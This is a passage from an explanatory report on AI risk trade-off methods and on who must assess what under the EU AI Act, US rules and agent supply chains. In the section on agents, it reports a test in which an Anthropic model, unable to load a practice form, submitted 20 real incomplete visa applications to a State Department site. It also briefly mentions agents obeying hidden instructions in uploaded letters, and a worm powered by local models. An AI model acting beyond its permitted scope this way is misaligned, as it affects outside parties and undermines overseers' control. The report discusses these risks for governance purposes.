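| 80 per cent developer, 20 per cent patients (0.6, 0.26, 0.14) | 6.86 | 6.74 | 6.06 |

With the developer's weights, System A beats System B by 7.4 to 6.8. With the patients' weights, B beats A by 6.5 to 4.7. Averaging the two sets of weights puts B ahead, but giving the developer's view 80 per cent of the influence puts A ahead, by 6.86 to 6.74. A wins only if the developer has more than 75 per cent of the influence, which is more than three times the patients' share. That is hard to justify, especially when the developer is selling one of the products.

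The patients' weights favour using no AI over using B, by 7.1 to 6.5. If the hospital had compared only the two systems, it might have concluded that the patients wanted B. Of the three options, B comes first only if the developer has between 37.5 and 75 per cent of the influence.

By these weights, one point of accuracy is worth 3.5 points of fairness to this developer, while one point of fairness is worth 2.5 points of accuracy to the patients. The main strength of the method is that it makes such differences visible. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by the US National Research Council, says that such techniques make people consider several dimensions of a risk and show which decision follows from which values.

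### What the totals hide

The totals look more precise than they are. If the hospital had scored System A's accuracy one point too high, and the correct score was 8, A's total with the developer's weights would fall to 6.7 and B would win.

The choice of scale can also change the result, so a weight means little unless people know what one point on each scale represents. Suppose the hospital measured accuracy by the share of urgent referrals each system found, and gave one point for every 2 percentage points above 70 per cent. System A found 88 per cent and System B found 84 per cent, so they scored 9 and 7. If the hospital had instead given one point for every 4 percentage points above 60 per cent, they would have scored 7 and 6. With the developer's weights, B would then have won by 6.1 to 6.0, although neither system had changed.

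The fairness score hides even more. Suppose the test used 1,000 urgent referrals, 200 of them for patients with dark skin, and that each option marked the same number of referrals as urgent:

| | Found among 200 patients with dark skin | Found among 800 other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 147 | 733 | 880 |
| System B | 149 | 691 | 840 |
| No AI | 150 | 650 | 800 |

The hospital took one point off the fairness score for every 3 percentage points of difference between the groups. The difference is about 18 percentage points for System A, 12 for System B and 6 for the nurses. But patients with dark skin do almost equally well under all three options. System A scores badly on fairness almost entirely because it finds more of the other patients.

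Some people would still object to spending money on a system that helps only one group. Others would think it perverse to miss 80 more urgent cases a year to keep the two groups' results closer together. A fairness score of 4 hides this disagreement, and the patients who gave fairness half the weight may not have known which position they were supporting.

Equal totals can also hide harm concentrated on a few people. Suppose late treatment causes lasting harm to 20 patients a year under each of two systems. Under the first, those harmed are 4 of the 200 patients with dark skin and 16 of the other 800, which is 2 per cent of each group. Under the second, they are 14 of the patients with dark skin and 6 of the others, so patients with dark skin face a risk more than nine times as high as everyone else's.

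The hospital could count harm to the smaller group double, which would bring the totals to 24 and 34, but it would have to defend the doubling. The National Academies point out that weighting everyone equally is also a value choice, and so is deciding whether to give extra protection to children or to people who did not choose the risk. Discounting future harm is another value choice. At 3 per cent a year, a death 20 years from now counts 55 per cent as much as a death today.

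### Minimum thresholds, strict priorities and vetoes

A minimum threshold stops a developer from making up for serious unfairness with high accuracy. If the hospital requires a score of at least 5 on every characteristic, it excludes System A whatever the weights, and must choose between System B and using no AI. This fits NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics.

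But with thresholds, a small difference in one score can decide the outcome. A system that scores 5 on everything passes, while one that scores 10, 10 and 4 fails. Measurement error can also affect the result when a score is near the threshold. If the standard error of System B's fairness score is one point, a true score of 5 would produce a measured score of 6 or more about 16 per cent of the time.

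The choice of what a threshold measures matters at least as much as the level at which it is set. For its follow-up calls, the hospital required that no group do worse than it did before. System A might well pass a fairness threshold based on that measure, because it finds 147 of the 200 patients with dark skin and the nurses find 150, a difference that could easily be chance. Management should set both the measure and the level before testing, because someone who already knew the scores could ensure that only A passed by setting the accuracy threshold at 8.

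Strict priority goes further by putting one value first and using the others only to break ties. If fairness comes first, the hospital should use no AI, and would have to decide the same way even if another system scored 7.9 on fairness and found every urgent case.

Treating small differences in scores as ties can lead to contradictions. Suppose systems A, B and C score 8, 7.3 and 6.6 on fairness, and 5, 6 and 7 on accuracy. The hospital compares two systems at a time and picks the fairer one, unless their fairness scores differ by less than one point, in which case it picks the more accurate one. B then beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so the winner depends on the order in which the hospital compares them.

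The hospital could not use an official EU ranking of values either. Attempts to strictly rank the EU's fundamental values and rights have failed so far (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, *AI Risk Assessment*, 2024). The EU AI Act comes closest to strict priority with its outright bans, for example on certain kinds of social scoring. But even the ban on police use of live biometric identification in public has narrow exceptions, such as for terrorist threats (Teichmann, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, 2026).

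A veto for the worst-affected group protects people whom a majority might otherwise sacrifice, but the worst-affected people can be different under each option. If patients with dark skin vetoed System A, the hospital would miss 80 more urgent cases a year than with it. The patients whose cases were missed could not be given a veto, because nobody knows in advance who they are. Several vetoes together can also block most proposals. If five groups each accept 80 per cent of proposals and decide independently, only 33 per cent get past all five. A narrower veto, which lets a group block only plans that leave it worse off than before, reduces both problems.

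### A proportionality test

Courts often have to decide whether protecting one right justifies restricting another, and many use a proportionality test. Novelli and colleagues propose such a test for the AI Act, based on the work of the legal theorist Robert Alexy. It has three parts:

- **Suitability**: the measure has to advance a legitimate goal.
- **Necessity**: no other measure would achieve the goal about as well with less damage to competing values.
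- **Balancing**: the goal has to be important enough to justify the damage that remains.

System A is suitable because it finds more urgent cases than the nurses. It also passes the necessity test, because System B is easier to explain but finds 40 fewer urgent cases. The hospital therefore still has to weigh finding those 40 cases against using a system whose decisions doctors mostly can't follow. But the necessity test is useful when the gain is small. If B found 875 urgent cases instead of 840, A would find only five more, and the hospital could reject A without agreeing on any weights.

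Novelli and colleagues also offer a formula for balancing. They designed it for regulators deciding how strictly to treat a particular use of AI:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

Here, I is how badly the safeguards interfere with the AI's purpose, such as public safety, and C is how important it is to protect a competing value, such as privacy. Wx and Wy are the general importance of the two values. Each quantity can be 1, 2, 4 or 16. The safeguards are proportionate if the result, W, is between 1 and 4. A higher result suggests they are too strict, and a lower one suggests they are too weak.

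In the paper's first example, W is (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4, just within the range. But C is 8 here, which isn't one of the permitted values. If C were 4, W would be 8 and the safeguards would fail, whereas if C were 16, W would be 2 and they would pass. The formula has the same fault as a numbered risk matrix, because its answer depends on arithmetic with categories. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can assign compulsory numbers to rights in advance, and say people could make the same comparisons without numbers. For a hospital, the three questions are probably more useful than the formula.

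### How much residual risk is acceptable?

Every option leaves some risk, including using no AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* that "zero tolerance" of risks to people's rights is unrealistic and that the law doesn't require it.

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable. The Act gives no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Teichmann concludes that a provider should be able to explain why the residual risk is minor, or why the safeguards and benefits outweigh it. Teichmann also concludes that nobody should deploy a system whose risk stays unacceptable.

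Like Novelli and colleagues, Teichmann interprets the Act using the British safety principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, an organisation keeps reducing a risk until the cost of the next step would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a second reading of some referrals would cost a hospital $60,000 a year and prevent harm that the hospital values at $40,000. The second reading would fail a simple cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the hospital should probably pay for it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. However, ALARP has no fixed ratio, and harm to a fundamental right is especially difficult to price.

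ALARP's fit with EU law is also uncertain. The European Commission once argued before the EU's Court of Justice that the UK's use of a similar formula broke EU rules on workplace safety, but the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the two were compatible. Under the AI Act, providers should eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", a phrase that doesn't mention cost and could require more than ALARP does.

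On either reading, what counts as acceptable changes over time. If System A's developer finds a way to identify 170 of the 200 urgent patients with dark skin, a hospital will need a very good reason to keep using the version that identifies 147.

### When a committee's votes contradict each other

A committee can use a sensible rule and still contradict itself. Suppose three people will approve System B only if it is accurate, fair and explainable enough:

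| | Accurate enough? | Fair enough? | Explainable enough? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Patient representative | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

A committee can accept, by majority vote, every reason for approving an AI system and then unanimously reject it, even if each member is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they can afford the loss, but all three vote against buying it because each rejects a different one of these claims. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

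If three members each say yes to each of three questions 80 per cent of the time, and all the answers are independent, majority votes on the questions will contradict the majority vote on the decision about one time in five. In practice, members' opinions are rarely independent, so the actual frequency could be quite different.

List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from members, counts the members equally and treats every question the same way. The committee therefore has to decide which votes settle the matter. If it uses the votes on the questions, it approves a system that no member wants. If it votes only on the decision, it rejects the system but can't give the company a reason that a majority supports. It should choose the procedure before anyone votes, because afterwards each side will prefer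 whichever procedure gives the result it wants.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the problem disappears if opinions have a one-dimensional structure, meaning that the members could stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yes votes were on one side and all the no votes on the other. The committee in the table can't do this because each member is the only one to say no to one of the questions and so would have to stand at an end of the line, but a line has only two ends. If the members talked before voting, they might discover that they differ mainly in how cautious they are, which would make such a line possible.

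### Deliberation alongside analysis

The main alternative to a fixed rule also relies on discussion. In *Understanding Risk*, the National Academies recommend an "analytic-deliberative process" in which specialists, officials and affected people discuss the problem while analysts study it, and each activity informs the other. The participants should agree in advance whether to use a technique such as a weighted sum, and for what purpose. They can then question the analysts and have them rerun the figures with different assumptions.

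At the hospital, a patient might ask why System A scores only 4 on fairness. After the analysts show her how many patients each option finds, she might give fairness less weight or ask for a different measure of it. A survey that only collected her weights would record her opinion of a score she couldn't interpret.

Deliberation also needs analysis. In 1989, the US government agreed to clean up a nuclear weapons site at Hanford, Washington, by 2018, because "thirty years seemed like a reasonable length of time". The agreement also set a date for removing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from the groundwater, although no technology existed to do it.

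The approach has also been used on AI. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that considered one of the conflicts the hospital faces.

The National Academies acknowledge several weaknesses of deliberation. It takes time and money, and people who benefit from delay can call for more of it. It can harden positions instead of bringing them closer, or produce a false consensus when a group is in a hurry. Some affected people can't afford to take part, or lack the technical help to do so effectively.

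Those in charge can also reject the result. A long, expensive project in California proposed a way to set priorities among environmental risks, and the governor rejected it almost immediately. In another case, several parties negotiated a rule on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The one important party that had refused to take part then persuaded the US Senate to override the agreement.

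There is also little systematic evidence that deliberation works. The National Academies say that nobody had carefully evaluated many of the examples they used, and that success had no clear definition. They also give a counterexample, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. Its findings were widely accepted even though it relied mainly on experts and took no formal input from the public.

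These are good reasons not to deliberate over every purchase, but the skin clinic seems a suitable case because the facts are fairly clear and the disagreement is mostly about values. Even then, talking may not produce agreement, and someone will still have to decide.

### What the decision record should contain

Whoever decides should leave a record that an outsider can check. The ICO recommends clear criteria for trade-off decisions, clear responsibility for them and an independent approval process, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles*. It wants organisations to document their methods and reasons to an "auditable standard". The hospital's record, which also lists what nobody measured, might look like this:

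| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Options | System A, System B, or nurses sorting referrals by hand |
| Rule | At least 5 on each characteristic, set before testing; then a vote on the whole decision |
| Evidence | Results on 1,000 urgent referrals; privacy not measured |
| Weights | B comes first if the developer's view has between 37.5 and 75 per cent of the influence and the patients' view has the rest |
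| Decision | System B for one year, because doctors can follow most of its decisions and so have a better chance of catching mistakes |
| Dissent | One dermatologist voted for System A, which found 40 more urgent cases |
| Residual risk | B misses about 160 urgent cases a year: 51 of 200 patients with dark skin and 109 of 800 others |
| Who bears it | Those patients; the hospital bears only the cost of later treatment and claims |
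| Review | After 12 months, or sooner if either company changes its system |

The entry on residual risk shows that System B misses 26 per cent of urgent cases among patients with dark skin, compared with 14 per cent among other patients. The scores did not show this gap, and System B passed the fairness threshold despite it. The dermatologist's dissent is also worth keeping, because next year's committee can test it by running System A on the year's referrals.

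## Who must assess what?

In the examples so far, the hospital assessed risks voluntarily and chose its own method. Laws increasingly require parts of this work and divide it among developers, deployers and regulators. The EU's AI Act divides the work in the most detail, but it leaves some risks that each party can reasonably regard as another's responsibility.

### Which systems the EU rules cover, and from when

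The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The second covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check under EU safety law. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software for sorting job applications, scoring credit and assisting in robotic surgery. The city's benefits model would be in the first group because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. The skin-clinic software would probably be in the second, as a medical device.

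The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for both groups. The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the Official Journal, the EU's legal record, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

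If a system is on the market before the rules start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same system, so a bank could buy a copy of an old credit-scoring model in 2029 and still be exempt. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. That deadline predates the Omnibus, but the Omnibus's delay to the rules gives cities another 16 months to buy systems that don't have to comply until then.

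The two groups also differ in what affected people get:

| System and deployer | High-risk rules apply from | Must the deployer assess effects on fundamental rights? | Can affected people demand an explanation under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits model, city | 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Credit scoring, private bank | 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting job applications, private company | 2 December 2027 | No | Yes |
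| Skin-clinic software regulated only as a medical device, public hospital | 2 August 2028 | No | No |

The last row is surprising, since a missed melanoma is at least as serious as a refused loan. Medical device law requires the manufacturer to provide safety evidence about the device, but the missing assessment would cover how this hospital uses it and on whom.

### What the provider has to assess

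Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It then takes measures against them and updates the assessment with data from real use. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Omnibus did not change this article.

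Article 9 also requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to aim for "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. The Act doesn't define an appropriate balance, so a provider could use any of the decision rules in the previous section.

Article 9(3) sets the most important limit on the provider's duty, which covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose the city cuts its staff, and caseworkers catch only one in five mistaken flags instead of four in five. Four times as many honest people would then lose their payments. The provider can warn the city about this and design clearer screens, and the Act requires it to consider the training the deployer is likely to have. But it can't hire caseworkers, so it could reasonably leave the staffing risk to the city.

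Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could cause harm, and the human oversight it needs. Performance for particular groups is required only "when appropriate". A company might report results by sex and age but not think of seasonal workers, so the city wouldn't learn from the instructions that the model flags 15 per cent of honest seasonal workers.

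### What the deployer has to assess

Most of the deployer's duties under Article 26 concern operating the system properly. The city has to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with enough training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It also has to make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

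The caseworkers have no comparable duties, since the Act treats the city as the deployer. An employer must, however, inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The Omnibus also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now "support the development" of that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

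Article 27 comes closest to the kind of assessment described in this report. It requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system from the Annex III list. Those deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt. The assessment has six parts:

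- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific harms those groups might suffer, taking the provider's information into account;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The city sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market. The city may reuse an assessment from a similar case or one the provider carried out. The Omnibus also lets it refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material. This saves work, but an assessment reused from a city with few seasonal workers would miss the people most at risk here.

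Article 27 doesn't require the city to consult any of those people. The Act's preamble says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. EU data protection law is a little stronger, because an organisation carrying out a data protection assessment has to seek people's views "where appropriate". A city that didn't want to consult the applicants could probably justify that under either text.

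The article also doesn't require the risks to be acceptable. Article 9 requires this of the provider, but the city could describe a serious harm accurately, submit the form and go ahead, unless another law stopped it. The article requires the city to describe human oversight, but not to measure it. The provider has to make oversight possible and the city has to assign someone to do it, but neither is explicitly required to count how many mistakes the caseworkers catch, although the residual risk depends heavily on this.

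Enforcement is uneven too. Article 99 sets maximum fines of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain duties, including those in Article 26 but not the assessment required by Article 27. Member states can set their own penalties for any breach, so a deployer that skips the assessment may still be penalised, depending on the country.

The Omnibus does help deployers find problems, because its new Article 4a lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias when no other data would do. Strict safeguards apply. The Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The city could therefore check whether the model treats disabled applicants worse, although the article doesn't require it to.

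### When a deployer becomes the provider

Even without writing any code, a deployer takes on all of the provider's duties under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the city bought its assistant to answer questions about office hours and forms. If it then uses the assistant to recommend whose benefits to stop, the city becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the requirements of Article 9.

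The original provider has to help. The Omnibus specifies that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. A provider that refuses can now be fined under the €15 million tier. But the duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the city ignores that statement, it still has to assess the system, but it can't inspect the training and has no right under this article to the provider's help.

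The rule seems fair to the company, which shouldn't have to support a use it prohibited. It is less good for the applicants, because a deployer that ignored the warning is probably not the best one to assess the system alone. The city's procurement officer can avoid the problem by reading the permitted uses before another department finds a new use for the system.

### What an applicant can do

The applicant's main right under the Act is the right to an explanation, in Article 86. She can demand one if the city bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or rights. The city must then tell her what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

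For example, the city might tell her that the model flagged her file because of three changes of address and that a caseworker confirmed the flag. She could then explain that she moves for harvest work. But the article doesn't entitle her to the model's error rate for people like her or to a new decision. She would need benefits law for that. People can use the right only if they know that a decision has gone against them, so it would do little for a patient whom nobody phoned.

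Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have more power because they can obtain documents about a system through that authority. An equality body with complaints from 30 seasonal workers could therefore examine evidence that none of the workers could get alone.

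### Missing standards and the argument over the delay

The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards are supposed to make them specific. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in the Official Journal) is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

Most of these standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first to appear, EN 18286, covers a provider's quality management system, which is the set of policies and procedures it uses to control its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for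 EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October. The others, including the one on risk management, were still in development. A provider can therefore follow an official standard for organising its work, but not yet for deciding whether the benefits model is too risky.

The EU gave this as a main reason for the delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before they knew what compliance required, and might have spent heavily on the wrong things. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), said that postponement would prevent legal uncertainty.

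Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has delayed the requirements without fixing that. The opposite criticism is that the delay harms affected people. At the city's rate of 98 a year, about 130 honest applicants would wrongly lose payments during the extra 16 months. The Act might not have prevented any of these losses, but it would have given many of the applicants a right to an explanation.

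The case for some delay was strong, because a duty that nobody can interpret does little to protect people. The case was weaker for duties that don't depend on technical standards. For example, a city can list the groups its system might harm, or tell an applicant what role the model played, without a technical standard.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Banks have only guidance, the OCC's framework, while federal agencies have rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires an agency to assess AI before using it for "high-impact" purposes, which include many decisions about benefits. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on the public, its costs and the plan for reassessing it. Someone in the agency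 who didn't work on the system must review the assessment, and the agency must formally accept the remaining risk.

This is stricter than Article 27 in requiring an independent review and making somebody answerable for accepting the risk. Agencies also have to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, for example if it would seriously obstruct important work, and agencies again have to consult the public only where appropriate. The memorandum doesn't bind cities or companies.

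Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 law would have required deployers to assess the impact of AI used in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops both requirements and relies instead on notice, an explanation after an adverse decision, and a chance to correct data and ask for human review. A rejected applicant may discover a mistake in her own file, but nobody has to check beforehand whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

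California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful models instead. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for such reports and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law starts on the same day and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

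These laws are mostly about catastrophic harm. California's definition covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The laws therefore address only some of NIST's seven characteristics, mainly safety and security in extreme cases, with some transparency and accountability. They barely address validity in ordinary use, privacy, explainability or fairness. A developer could comply with all three laws while its model gave worse advice to people who write in poor English. A hospital that buys a model from such a developer has some evidence that the developer has thought about disasters, but still has to find out for itself whether the model works for its patients.

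### General-purpose models

Assessment is harder to divide when a system has a supply chain. One company developed the model behind the city's assistant, another built the assistant, and the city runs it. The model's developer can't foresee every use, while the city can't inspect how the model was trained. The experts in the Delphi study described earlier gave developers of general-purpose AI a high share of responsibility for nearly every risk, but a developer that knows nothing about housing benefit can't assess the risk to a seasonal worker.

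The EU has applied separate duties to AI models since August 2025. A model's developer must document it and give companies that integrate it into a system enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. This information includes the model's permitted uses and the type and origin of its training data, subject to trade secrets. The developer doesn't have to give it to a city that only uses a finished chatbot, so the city depends on what the chatbot's provider passes on.

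Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns the model developers' duties into practical commitments. It is voluntary and has three chapters. Under the chapters on transparency and copyright, a developer fills in a standard documentation form, answers requests from companies building on the model, and adopts a policy for respecting copyright. The chapter on safety and security is only for the most capable models, which the Act regards as posing "systemic risk". Their developers commit to:

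- assessing four risks in every case, namely weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- looking for other risks on a similar scale, including risks to fundamental rights;
- deciding in advance what level of risk they will accept;
- using independent evaluators in most cases;
- reporting to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, before release and after serious incidents.

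Signing the code of practice is useful evidence of compliance, but according to the European Parliament note, only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, and by October the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. The AI Office can also test a model itself and demand access to its source code. But the code of practice deals with very large-scale harms. Like the American laws, it leaves the ordinary mistakes of a benefits assistant to the companies and public bodies further down the supply chain.

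Those mistakes can be hard to predict because each party has only some of the figures needed. Suppose the developer knows that its model misreads 1 in 100 documents, the software company knows that its assistant reads six documents for each claim, and the city knows that it handles 10,000 claims a year. If the errors are independent, the assistant misreads at least one document in about 585 claims a year (10,000 × (1 − 0.99^6)).

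### Agents

Once the assistant becomes an agent that acts on claims by itself, the developer has even more to foresee. An agent with 20 functions, such as reading a file or sending a letter, has 8,000 possible sequences of three steps. The developer can test a sample of these, but the person giving the instructions decides which ones the agent attempts.

A sensible rule is to give each question to the party that can best answer it, and then to make sure that party gets what it needs from the others:

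| Question about the city's agent | Best placed to answer | Needs from somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help someone break into a computer network? | Model developer | Reports of misuse after release |
| Will the agent obey hidden instructions in an uploaded letter? | Software company | The model's known weaknesses |
| How often does it get this city's claims wrong? | City | A test version and complete logs |
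| Is this instruction safe to give? | Caseworker | A plain description of what the agent will do before it acts |
| Has it made a mistake about me? | Applicant | Notice that an agent acted, and a person to contact |

EU law covers the middle of this table reasonably well if the system is high-risk. It covers less when the user is a private person, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose someone uses a personal AI agent to oppose a neighbour's planning application, and the agent sends the council 200 false objections. The provider still has duties, but the user is not a deployer and so has no duty under the Act to oversee the agent or assess what it might do to the neighbour.

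An agent may affect people who have no connection to anyone who built or used it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Because the model was still in testing, an assessment that began at deployment would have come too late. An assessment that covered only developers, deployers and users would also have left out the State Department.

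In response, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. Disclosure by developers works when a company can see what its model has done. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and agents also need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. The developer of an open model may never learn of such an attack, because the model runs on other people's machines.

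Responsibility after an incident is also unsettled. NIST's May 2026 workshop included a panel on roles and responsibilities "in the era of AI Agents". In its bulletin on the results, NIST left the division between developers, deployers and users for future work, and also listed monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as areas that need attention. These problems are connected. If the city's agent wrongly closes a claim, the developer may have the record of what the model produced, the software company may have the record of which functions the agent used, and the city may have the claim itself. Each party can plausibly blame another until somebody puts the three together.

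NIST plans separate work on attacks against AI and on harm from misuse and malfunction. Its opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe the misuse and malfunction work as concentrating on harm "particularly to national security and public safety". A wrongly closed benefit claim is unlikely to be a priority there, so the city would do better to specify in its contracts who can stop the agent, how quickly each company must hand over its records, and who has to tell the applicant.

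## Have full assessments worked in practice?

A law or contract can make a city assess its model, but welfare applicants benefit only if the assessment changes a decision or prevents harm. Amsterdam's attempt is unusually well documented. The city spent four years on Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, and was both its developer and deployer. The city followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI, tested the model on real applicants, could not rule out bias, and dropped it. The people involved still disagree about whether that was a success.

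### What Amsterdam wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. He said this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people". His account is in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

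The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection, since people who receive benefits by mistake may have to pay them back.

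It also had a recent scandal to avoid repeating. Over six years, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud. An algorithm had helped select these parents, and the scandal brought down the national government in 2021.

Amsterdam therefore chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model that lets staff see how much each input contributes to a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

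The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A model trained on such data tends to score people as if half of all applicants deserved investigation. Suppose the true share was 7 per cent, and the scores were accurate on training data in which exactly half the cases deserved investigation. A score of 0.56 would then mean only about a 9 per cent chance that a real applicant deserved investigation. The city also admitted that the label depended partly on the judgement of whoever applied it.

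### Who approved it and who objected

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, a public Dutch database, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment, an ethical guide and a quick security scan. Together with the tests for accuracy and bias, these covered most of NIST's seven characteristics. The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved.

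It took precautions with people as well as with the model. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes a six-question checklist that staff had to complete before sending a flagged application for investigation. The application form mentioned the algorithm and let people opt out, though nobody did. Çapkurt, a legal scholar, is also vice-chair of the commission that approved the project.

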